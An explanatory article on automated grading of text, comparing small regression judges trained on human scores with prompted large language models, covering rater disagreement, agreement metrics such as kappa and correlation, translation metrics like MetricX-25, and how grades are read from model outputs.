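# Small judge models trained on human scores compared with prompted large models

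## Automated grading and the two ways to build a judge

An automated judge is a program that reads a text and gives it a score meant to match the score people would give. Developers of chatbots, translation systems and essay-marking software use such judges because their systems produce or receive far more text than people can read. For example, a company that wants to score 100,000 chatbot answers for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity needs 300,000 scores, or 900,000 ratings if three people grade every answer. If it can pay people to grade only about 3,000 of the answers, a judge has to score the rest. There are two common ways to build one.

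A *regression judge* is trained on the 3,000 graded answers. Regression means fitting a model to output numbers close to known ones, here the scores that people gave. The company takes a small language model already trained on a large body of text and adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until its scores come close to the human ones. The resulting judge takes in an answer and returns only a number, or three numbers if the company trained it on all three qualities. Anyone who wants to know why an answer got a 2 for accuracy therefore has to read the answer.

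A *prompted judge* needs no graded answers to start. The company writes down what it means by helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, sends that description with each answer to a large general-purpose language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, and asks for a grade. The model's weights don't change. Because the model replies in words, it can return a number alone or with reasons. The company still needs human scores to check whether the judge's grades match them, so it uses some of the 3,000 graded answers to check whichever kind of judge it builds.

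### Human scores

A *human score* is the number that a rater gives a text under stated guidelines, or the average of several raters' numbers. Raters usually score one *criterion* at a time, a single quality such as fluency or factual accuracy. A *rubric* describes in writing what each point on a criterion's scale means. For accuracy on a scale from 0 to 4, a rubric might reserve 0 for an answer that is entirely wrong, 2 for one with a correct main claim but wrong details, and 4 for one with no errors. Criteria can be as narrow as the user likes. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether a text is readable for a child.

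Good human scores take work to collect. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected scores for about 21,000 chatbot answers on five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Roughly 1,000 people took part. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Agreement between raters was poor at first, at 0.465 for helpfulness on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team then clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as whether a rater judging coherence should consider earlier turns of the conversation, and agreement on helpfulness rose to 0.706. Part of that rise came from filtering, because the team also kept only the three ratings per answer that agreed best and removed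 raters who often differed from the others. By the end it had discarded about half of all the ratings. When agreement on helpfulness had reached 0.706, agreement on coherence was only 0.387.

Averaging is the usual way to turn several ratings into one score. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people rate each of 300 answers from 0 to 100 and took the mean,

$$H_i = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} H_{ij},$$

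where $H_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s score for answer $i$. The mean smooths out one rater's slip or bad mood. It can also hide a real split. If one rater gives a text 4 and another gives it 8, a judge that answers 6 looks perfect against the average and matches neither person. For this reason *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), a study of automated grading for creative tasks, compares the judge with each rater separately and averages the two results afterwards.

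*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives three reasons why raters disagree, adopted from the researchers Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. Sometimes the guidelines leave a gap, so that in a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", one person labels Berlin a place and another an organisation. The text may also lack context, such as who wrote a slur, which can determine whether it is hateful. Finally, raters may differ in background, experience or mood.

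When people disagree about chatbot answers, differences in taste seem to matter more than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings in two datasets, one of which was HelpSteer2 with its high-disagreement samples restored. Raters disagreed about which of two answers was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the pairs in the other dataset. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague question. For example, two chatbots were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and raters differed over which answer they preferred.

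When human raters disagree, no judge can match them all with a single score. *GrowLoop* (2026) found that a panel of experts was unanimous on only about half of chatbot responses. It proposes that a judge should have to match the experts when they agree, but only fall within the range of their opinions when they don't. Most comparisons of judges still use the average human score as the target, so part of a judge's measured error comes from disagreement among the raters.

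### Grading one text or choosing between two

The company in the example wants each answer scored on its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this single-answer grading and contrasts it with pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences that separate grades would miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly. If 20 chatbots answer one question, there are 20 answers to grade but 190 pairs to compare. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how good the winning answer is, since both answers may be bad.

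Either kind of judge can work with or without a *reference*, which is a correct or expert-written answer to compare against. In translation, the reference is normally a human translation of the same sentence. References help most when an answer is either right or wrong. When Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge on mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when the instructions included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers under review. For a request such as a poem or some advice, a reference covers only one of many good answers, and writing 100,000 references would take the kind of human work that a judge is meant to save.

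### Five measures of agreement

Suppose people and a judge have both scored the same $n$ texts. The human score of text $i$ is $y_i$, and the judge's score is $\hat{y}_i$.

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the two scores, in points on the scale:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

*Mean squared error* is the average of the squared distances, so that one miss of 4 points weighs as much as sixteen misses of 1 point:

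$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Regression judges usually learn by making this number as small as they can on the graded texts.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores along a straight line, from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (exactly in line). The bars stand for averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i}(y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

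*Spearman correlation* measures whether the judge puts the texts in the same order as people do. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the scores, and if no two texts tie it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$. Texts with equal scores share the average of the ranks they fill, which is the rule in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), a contest for automated judges. If people score four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 5, the order is right and Spearman is 1, while Pearson is only 0.80.

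*Quadratic weighted kappa* measures how far two sets of whole-number scores agree beyond chance, with a penalty that grows as the square of the gap:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,P(a,b)}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,P_{\text{people}}(a)\,P_{\text{judge}}(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are points on the scale, and $P(a,b)$ is the share of texts that people scored $a$ and the judge scored $b$. $P_{\text{people}}(a)$ is the share of all texts that people scored $a$, and $P_{\text{judge}}(b)$ is the share that the judge scored $b$. Their product is the share expected if the two sets of scores were independent. The numerator is therefore the mean squared error, and the denominator is the error that randomly shuffling the judge's scores would give on average. Kappa needs whole numbers, so decimal scores must be rounded first. *SAGE* (2026), a system for reviewing grant applications, rounds scores only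 for kappa. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) follows a common convention in education that treats a kappa above 0.70 as substantial agreement and above 0.80 as strong.

These measures can give very different results for the same judge. Suppose people scored four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. A lenient judge might give them 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a muddled judge might give them 3, 2, 3 and 2.

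| Measure | Lenient judge | Muddled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | −0.33 |

The muddled judge and the lenient judge have the same mean absolute error, though the muddled judge cannot tell the best text from the worst. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports measures of both distance and order to guard against this problem. Correlations have the opposite weakness, since the lenient judge gets a perfect correlation although it is wrong about every text. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) distinguishes association from agreement and prefers kappa, the most common measure in the studies it collects.

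Which failure matters depends on the job. The lenient judge is good enough for finding the company's best thousand answers, but not for withdrawing every answer that people would score below 3, because it will let the 2s through. Real judges can fail in both ways at once. A prompted model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) missed Tiwari's human averages by 27.7 points out of 100, mostly by scoring too high, and its Pearson correlation with them was 0.275.

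### From translation metrics to GPT-4

Regression judges came to prominence in machine translation. For years researchers had scored translations with formulas such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference and so gives little credit to a good translation in different words. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trained BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, first on about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia sentences and then on a few thousand human ratings. On the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition, the trained model's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, against 0.48 for BLEU. Later that year, *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a multilingual judge that reads the original sentence as well as the translation and the reference. For most language pairs with English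 as the source, a version trained on only 12,000 scored translations did about as well as one trained on 173,000 examples with a different kind of human score.

Prompted grading spread in 2023, once GPT-4 was available. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and of one criterion and asked for a score from 1 to 5, with no reference and no training on human scores. On news summaries, its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human scores over four criteria, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method, a smaller model trained for evaluation. Zheng and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, against the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties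 counted, the figures for the first part of each question fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but these lower figures suggest that human votes are a much less consistent standard than the first figures imply.

The two approaches soon mixed, because small models can also learn to write verdicts. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4. The models write a score for each of two answers and then, if asked, their reasons. Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples written by GPT-4. It writes feedback and then a score from 1 to 5. Both differ from regression on human scores because they write their scores as text and learned to imitate GPT-4. JudgeLM's agreement of over 90% is with GPT-4, so it shows that JudgeLM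 imitates GPT-4 closely, but not how well GPT-4 judges. Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus with people on 45 rubrics and found a Pearson correlation of 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4. Large models can be trained by regression too. Wang and colleagues trained models of 70 and 340 billion parameters to output five numbers per answer, one for each HelpSteer2 criterion, by minimising mean squared error.

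## How a regression judge is trained and used

### From text to number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, and it answers "About eight minutes for a firm yolk". The company with 3,000 graded answers wants to score this new answer for helpfulness. The judge's software joins the question and the answer into one string, with a label in front of each, and splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *backbone*, the pretrained language model that makes up nearly all of the judge, then computes a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, so "firm" gets different numbers here than in a text about a law firm. In BERT-base, a version of Google's BERT with 108 million parameters, each vector has 768 numbers.

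A short answer produces a few vectors and a long one produces hundreds, so the judge has to combine them into one. This step is *pooling*, and its simplest form is to take the average. The *regression head*, a small layer on top of the backbone, then multiplies each number in the pooled vector by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = w \cdot z + b$$

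Here $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights. On BERT-base, the head has only 769 weights. The output $\hat{y}$ might be 2.7.

The head starts with random weights, so its first scores mean nothing. During training, the software scores a small batch of graded answers and measures the error against the human scores. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Training usually changes the weights in the backbone as well as the head. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, trained a judge of school essays this way, 16 essays at a time. They stopped when 20 passes through the training essays had brought no improvement on a separate set of graded essays. After training, the weights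 stay fixed, and scoring a new text takes one pass through the model.

Judges differ in how they feed text to the backbone. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge for translations into African languages that encodes the original sentence, the translation and the reference separately, pools each into a vector, and feeds the three vectors together into a small network. Other judges put all the texts into one string, so the backbone can relate words in the translation to words in the original as it computes their vectors. Long texts may be cut short. The part of Choi and colleagues' judge that reads the essay as a whole takes only 512 tokens, although essays on one of the eight topics average 650 words. A second part reads up to 60 sentences one by one, which makes up for some of the loss.

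### Why squared error leads to the average

Most regression judges learn by minimising the mean squared error defined earlier. This choice determines what the score means. Take one text $x$, let $Y$ be the score that a randomly chosen rater would give it, and let $m$ be the average of $Y$ for that text. If the judge outputs a number $c$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2 \mid x] + 2(m-c)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-m \mid x] + (m-c)^2.$$

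The middle term is zero because the average of $Y$ is $m$. The first term is the spread of the raters' scores, which the judge can't change. Only $(m-c)^2$ depends on the judge's output, and it is smallest when $c = m$. The judge's best output is therefore the average human score for that text.

Squared error gives a lone dissenting rater more influence over a judge's output than absolute error does. The best output for squared error is the average rating, while the best for absolute error is the median, the value with as many ratings above it as below. If four raters give a text 2, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 3.75 and the median is 4. An output of 3.75 has a mean squared error of 1.19, against 1.25 for an output of 4, but its mean absolute error is 0.875, against 0.75 for 4. If the harshest rater had given 0 instead of 2, the average would fall to 3.25 and the median would still be 4.

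In practice most texts in a training set have a single score, often already an average. The argument still applies, because a judge has to give similar scores to texts that its backbone represents in similar ways, and squared error pushes those scores toward the average of the texts' human scores. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) argues that if each human score is a true score plus a rater's error, and the errors average out to zero, a judge that learns to predict the noisy scores is also learning to predict the true ones. The judge can then be more accurate than the individual scores it learned from. But an error that all the raters share won't average out, and the judge will learn it too.

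### Why the scores bunch together

A judge that predicts averages will give scores that vary less than the human ones. The variance of human scores splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The variance of the human scores has two parts. The first is the variance of an ideal judge's scores. The second is the variance that the judge can't predict from the text, which includes disagreement between raters and any qualities that the backbone fails to detect. The second part is never zero in practice, so the judge's scores cluster closer to the middle than the human scores do.

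A regression judge's scores vary less than human scores, and the gap is larger when the judge correlates less with people. For an ideal squared-error judge, the standard deviation of its scores is the human standard deviation times the Pearson correlation. If the correlation is 0.7 and human scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. If the relationship is also a straight line, texts that people scored 5 get about 4 from the judge on average, and texts that people scored 1 get about 2. With bell-shaped scores, people would put 16% of texts below 2 and the judge only 8%. A company that used the judge to withdraw every answer scoring below a fixed cut-off, such as 2, would therefore miss many of the bad ones.

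The judge's scores have a narrower spread than human scores even when training has worked properly. Texts that the judge scores at 4 have an average human score of 4, and some of the texts that people scored at 5 got that score from lenient raters. Problems arise when someone assumes that the two sets of scores have the same spread.

Stretching the scores restores the spread, but at a price. Uto gives an approximation for quadratic weighted kappa that makes the price easy to work out. When the judge's average score equals the human one, as it does in the example above, it simplifies to

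$$\kappa \approx \frac{2rs}{1+s^2},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation and $s$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human scores. Stretching raises $s$ from 0.7 to 1 and kappa from about 0.66 to 0.70, yet mean squared error rises too, from 0.51 to 0.60. The ranking of the texts stays the same. So a team that reports kappa has a reason to stretch and a team that reports squared error has a reason not to, although both may have the same judge.

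Choi and colleagues applied this kind of stretch by comparing predicted and human scores at the top and bottom of a separate set of graded essays and moving the ends of the judge's range accordingly. Average kappa across the criteria rose from 0.593 to 0.630 for a judge trained on 32 essays, and from 0.701 to 0.712 for one trained on about 1,000. The method needs the highest and lowest predictions in the batch, so it can't score essays one at a time as they arrive.

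Prompted judges also bunch their scores, so squared error can't be the only cause. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that every prompted model it tested at three British universities gave marks clustered around 61 out of 100. Matching the human spread required stretching the marks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, which again reduced absolute accuracy without changing the order.

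### Encoders and converted decoders

BERT is an *encoder*, which computes each token's vector from the whole text. The models behind chatbots are *decoders*, which learn to predict the next token, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A decoder's vectors for the opening of an essay therefore contain nothing about how it ends. A developer building a judge on a decoder can either use the last token's vector alone, since it depends on the whole text, or remove the restriction so that every vector does, and let the model adapt during training.

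Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of encoders and decoders in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with nearly the same recipe. On a classification test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters got 89.2% right and a decoder with 400 million got 88.2%. Giving the decoders another 50 billion tokens of encoder-style training did not close the gap. The study did not test how well the models predict human scores.

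*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) converted Google's Gemma 2 decoders into encoders and included a regression task. The models were trained on 5,749 sentence pairs to predict how similar in meaning people found the two sentences. The converted Gemma with 2 billion parameters reached a Spearman correlation of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for BERT-large and 0.869 for a version of Google's older T5 model with 6.5 billion parameters. A Gemma with 9 billion parameters scored only slightly higher, at 0.926. Since the larger T5 did worse than the smaller Gemma, size alone can't explain the result, and Gemma's newer pretraining probably matters more.

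Lifting the restriction on attention hardly mattered for this task, where the smaller Gemma already reached 0.921 with last-token pooling. It mattered much more for a Gemma that averaged all its token vectors, which scored 84.5 over the full set of language tasks with the restriction, while the best version without it scored 89.4. Dropout raised the correlation on the similarity task from 0.910 to 0.924. It switches off a random tenth of the model's internal units at each training step, which keeps the model from relying on accidental patterns. Large decoders usually train without dropout because they have so much data, but a few thousand human scores are far easier to memorise.

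The two studies are compatible. An encoder is the better starting point for this kind of work when size and training data are equal. But few large encoders exist, so developers usually have to choose between a small encoder and a much larger converted decoder.

### MetricX-25 in detail

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, Google's entry in the 2025 WMT translation evaluation contest. The team started from Gemma 3, a decoder with 12 billion parameters, turned it into an encoder with average pooling, and put a regression head on top. The model is small only compared with the largest general-purpose models.

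In one of their examples, the input contains a Czech sentence, a British English reference and the translation "It was like having felt a draft from a grave." Each text is labeled with its language and, for English, the country, because "draft" is a normal spelling in the United States but the British reference has "draught". The last line of the input specifies the type of human score to predict. The team also tried adding instructions that explained the task, but these did not improve the finished judge, presumably because it had already learned the task from the training scores.

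The score-type line is there because translation researchers have collected human scores in several ways. For *direct assessment*, mostly non-experts rate a translation from 0 to 100, and these scores cover nearly 50 language pairs. For *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so 0 is a perfect score. MQM scores are more reliable but cover only a few language pairs. For *ESA* (error span annotation), a newer method, experts mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. The contest used both MQM and ESA, but ESA was only a year old, so direct assessment scores were used in its place for training.

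Training had two stages. The first used direct assessment scores from 2015 to 2023, normalised for each rater:

$$z = \frac{y - \mu_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma_{\text{rater}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{rater}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{rater}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. A 60 from a harsh rater who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1, and so does an 85 from a lenient rater who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5. The team then averaged the results for each translation, flipped the sign so that lower meant better, as in MQM, and limited the values to between −1 and 1. The second stage mixed MQM and direct assessment scores in equal parts. The team converted the raw direct assessment scores to the MQM scale, on which 80 out of 100 becomes 5, so the model had only one scale to learn. The score type in each input indicated which pattern of scoring to follow.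 Each stage ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples on 64 of Google's AI chips.

To test the recipe, the team measured how often different versions ranked pairs of translations in the same order as people did. On English to German with MQM scores, a version trained only on direct assessment got 50.4%, while one trained only on MQM and one trained on the tagged mixture both got 54.7%. On the ESA scores, the mixture did about as well as the version trained only on direct assessment, so one head can learn two human scales without losing accuracy on either. Running both stages raised the English to German figure to 55.7%. The team trained each version only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. The finished judge beat its predecessor at scoring individual translations, but not consistently at ranking translation systems.

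People rarely have to grade an empty translation, so human scores alone did little to teach the judge to mark one down. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the invented examples that the team used to fill such gaps in the previous version's training data. An empty translation got the worst score, 25, as did a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject, while a translation missing only its final full stop got 1. The judge rated an empty translation worse than the real one in 51% of cases without these examples, about what guessing would achieve, and in 94% with them.

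### Scoring several criteria

The company in the running example wants scores for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and it could train a separate judge for each. To add a fourth criterion, such as politeness, it would collect politeness scores and train one more judge, without changing the others. But every answer would have to go through every judge.

A shared backbone with one head per criterion returns all the scores in a single pass. *HelpSteer2*'s judges work this way, as does the judge in *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment* (2026), which scores language learners reading aloud for accuracy, fluency and prosody (rhythm and intonation). Choi and colleagues' essay judge has 120.7 million shared parameters and 13.8 million for each criterion, so three criteria take 162 million parameters, while three separate judges would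 take 403 million. The training loss is a weighted sum of the heads' squared errors, and the developer chooses the weights. If an essay has no score for a criterion, the software leaves that head out of the sum, so datasets with different criteria can train the same judge.

Such a judge needs another head to score politeness. The company can freeze the backbone and train only the new head, which leaves the old scores unchanged but limits the new head to information the backbone already represents. If it retrains the whole model, the politeness scores may be better, but the other scores will shift and need checking again.

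The criterion can also go into the input, as the score type does in MetricX-25. A single head then produces the scores for every criterion, and a line such as "Criterion: clarity" selects which one to return. Adding a criterion requires graded examples with the new label but no new model components. However, each criterion needs a separate pass through the model, and a user can easily make the mistake of entering "Criterion: politeness" into a judge that never trained on politeness scores, which will still return a plausible number. A judge trained on many criteria, each described in words, might handle a closely related new one, but checking this requires human scores for that criterion.

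### How many human scores, and how good

Choi and colleagues trained their judge on different numbers of graded essays per topic. The table gives the average kappa across eight topics for the plain judge and for one with every improvement they tried. These improvements were stretched scores, an extra round of fine-tuning, a combination of several trained models and, in every row but the last, additional training on the judge's own most confident scores for ungraded essays.

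| Training essays per topic | Plain judge | With all improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.494 | 0.627 |
| 32 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| 128 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
| about 1,000 | 0.720 | 0.744 |

Going from 16 training essays to 32 improved the plain judge more than twice as much as going from 128 to about 1,000. The first three rows understate the grading work, because the team used an equal number of additional graded essays to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. The result for 32 essays therefore required 64 graded essays in total.

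Adding scores from related tasks can help a judge when the target task has few scores of its own, but can hurt when it has more. Choi and colleagues trained a judge on essays from all eight topics together. It did better than a judge trained on the target topic alone when there were only 16 or 32 essays per topic, but about 0.04 worse when there were 128, despite having eight times the data.

The number of human scores needed depends on the task. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which trains a small network to correct a prompted model's scores, got reasonably good results from about 150 graded conversations and stopped improving between 600 and 740. *NLPeer* (2022) trained models to predict a peer reviewer's score from the text of the review and the paper's abstract. On three of five datasets, they did no better than guessing the average score every time. *NLPeer* attributes this to the size of the datasets,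 but also notes that reviewers' scores often don't match what they wrote. Adding more scores with this mismatch would help less.

The quality of the scores matters in two ways. Random errors slow the judge's learning, and they also limit how well any judge can appear to do. Uto expresses this through *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between texts. With $J$ raters per text, it is

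$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/J},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ that of one rater's errors. Even a perfect judge can't correlate with the human scores by more than $\sqrt{\rho}$. If rater errors vary as much as the true scores do, the limit is 0.71 with one rater per text and 0.87 with three. In Uto's noisiest simulation, two raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.48, but a perfect judge agreed with their average at 0.80. A judge can therefore agree with the average score better than two people agree with each other and still be far from perfect.

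Errors that raters share are worse because adding more raters doesn't remove them. ETS, the American testing organisation, lists several that are common among essay raters. Some raters are consistently lenient or severe, which normalising each rater's scores can correct. Others avoid the ends of the scale, and a judge trained on their scores will cluster its own even more tightly around the middle. Raters also let one impression affect their scores on every criterion (the halo effect), and the judge will learn to do the same.

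Li and colleagues show how much cleaning a large collection may need. They gathered more than 63,000 scores for translations into 13 African languages, with two raters for each language. On a shared set of 300 translations, the correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.25 for Zulu to 0.76 for Twi. For Zulu and Igbo, the languages with the weakest agreement, they kept only about 1,900 and 1,500 of roughly 6,300 scores each. For every language, they also discarded translations that had a very high human score but shared very little text with the reference. That rule removes careless ratings, but it also removes good translations that use different words from the reference, which are the cases where a trained judge ought to beat a word-matching formula like BLEU.

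Leaving out some training data can improve a judge. For MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues found that the 2021 direct assessment scores for translations into English made the judge worse, so they dropped them. Dropping the 2020 MQM scores, which came from professionals, also helped.

### Training on preferences instead of scores

Many chatbot developers use a *reward model*, which has the same parts as a regression judge but usually learns from comparisons. Raters see two answers and pick the better one, and training pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Suganthan and colleagues describe a family of such ranking losses. With one winner and one loser, the version they use becomes

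$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{win}}}}{e^{s_{\text{win}}} + e^{s_{\text{lose}}}},$$

where each $s$ is the number that the head gives an answer. Only the difference between the two numbers matters. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The raters never have to agree on what a 3 means, which makes their work easier, but the resulting scores have no fixed zero and no connection to a rubric. Such a model can pick the best of ten answers. To find every answer that people would score below 3, the company would first have to match its output to human scores. The name can mislead, since some reward models, including those trained on *HelpSteer2*, learn by regression on scores.

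### What a single number leaves out

On the MQM scale, a score of 5 can mean one major error or five minor ones. A translator who wants to fix the text needs to know which, but MetricX-25's score doesn't show this. Juraska and colleagues built a separate model for this, GemSpanEval, which writes out each error it finds with its severity and category.

A judge trained on average scores also can't show where the raters disagreed, but a second output that predicts disagreement can recover some of that information. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trained models to predict how much raters would differ over a text, and the predictions had a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual spread. That might be enough to choose which texts should get another rater, but not to estimate how much people disagree about a particular text.

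A score alone doesn't show how uncertain the judge is. Choi and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by leaving dropout switched on and scoring each ungraded essay ten times. Kappa was about 0.28 lower for the essays whose ten scores varied most than for a sample whose scores were steady. A company could use the same method to send the least certain answers to human raters, but it would have to run the judge ten times on every answer.

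## How a prompted judge produces a grade

### A complete prompt

A prompted judge has never trained on the company's graded answers, so it has to get from its instructions what a regression judge learns from training. To grade the egg answer for helpfulness, the company could send a model the text in the right-hand column below.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | A user asked a chatbot a question. Grade the chatbot's answer on the criterion below. |
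| Criterion | Helpfulness: how well the answer gives the user what they need. |
| Rubric | 1: no use to the user. 2: on the subject, but with little the user can act on. 3: usable, but something important is missing. 4: usable, with a small gap. 5: everything the user needs. |
| Scale | Use whole numbers from 1 to 5. |
| Text | The user asked how long to boil an egg. The chatbot answered: "About eight minutes for a firm yolk." |
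| Output format | Reply with the number only. |

The company's software puts a new question and answer into the text row each time and leaves the rest unchanged. To grade politeness, the company would rewrite the criterion and the rubric and could start the same afternoon. The output format matters because a program has to find the grade in the reply, and it can't turn "somewhere between 4 and 5, I think" into a single whole number.

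The rubric takes the most effort to write, but it may add little. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) gave several models increasingly detailed prompts and compared their scores with human ones on 34 criteria. When the prompt asked only about quality in general, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.414 with the human scores. Naming the criterion raised this to 0.468, and adding a definition and a description of every point on the scale raised it only to 0.469. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gained more from the full rubric (0.294 to 0.352), while Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium did worse with it (0.367 to 0.334). GPT-4 Turbo probably gained little because a large model already judges qualities like fluency and coherence much as the raters do. A company with an unusual definition of helpfulness would probably gain more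 from writing it down.

Some of a small model's agreement with human scores may not come from the instructions. Murugadoss and colleagues also measured how predictable each model found each text, without asking for a grade. For one small model, Mistral, predictability correlated with human scores at 0.324, compared with 0.311 for the grades it wrote with the full rubric.

### Three ways to read the grade

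After processing the prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that for the egg answer it gives 0.2 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.3 to "5".

The simplest way to get a grade is to take the most probable token, so the written answer is 4.

The software can also draw the token at random, according to the probabilities, and average several draws. In this example a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of 20 draws usually lands within about 0.16 of the true mean. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draws are. At 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Murugadoss and colleagues averaged 20 draws at a temperature of 0.3, which in the example raises the chance of drawing a 4 from 50% to 81%.

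If the model's provider reveals the probabilities, the software can skip the draws and calculate the expected value:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{s} s\,p(s)}{\sum_{s} p(s)} = \frac{3 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.3}{1} = 4.1$$

Here $s$ runs over the scores on the scale and $p(s)$ is the probability of the token for that score. The division matters when the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) leaves it out. Its method goes through the tokens from most to least likely, adding up score times probability, and stops at the first token that isn't a number. If only 90% of the probability falls on numbers, the resulting grade is 10% too low.

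An expected value of 4.1 is the average of the grades the model might output, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike a regression judge's output, it isn't an estimate of the average human score, because the model hasn't been trained to match those probabilities to how the company's raters would split. Converting the grade to the human scale requires some human scores.

### Why written grades tie

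Suppose a second answer has probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same three scores. Its expected value is lower, at 3.7, but the written grade is again 4. Whole-number grades hide every difference that doesn't change which score is most probable. This creates many ties, so someone who wants the company's best thousand answers may find twenty thousand with the top grade.

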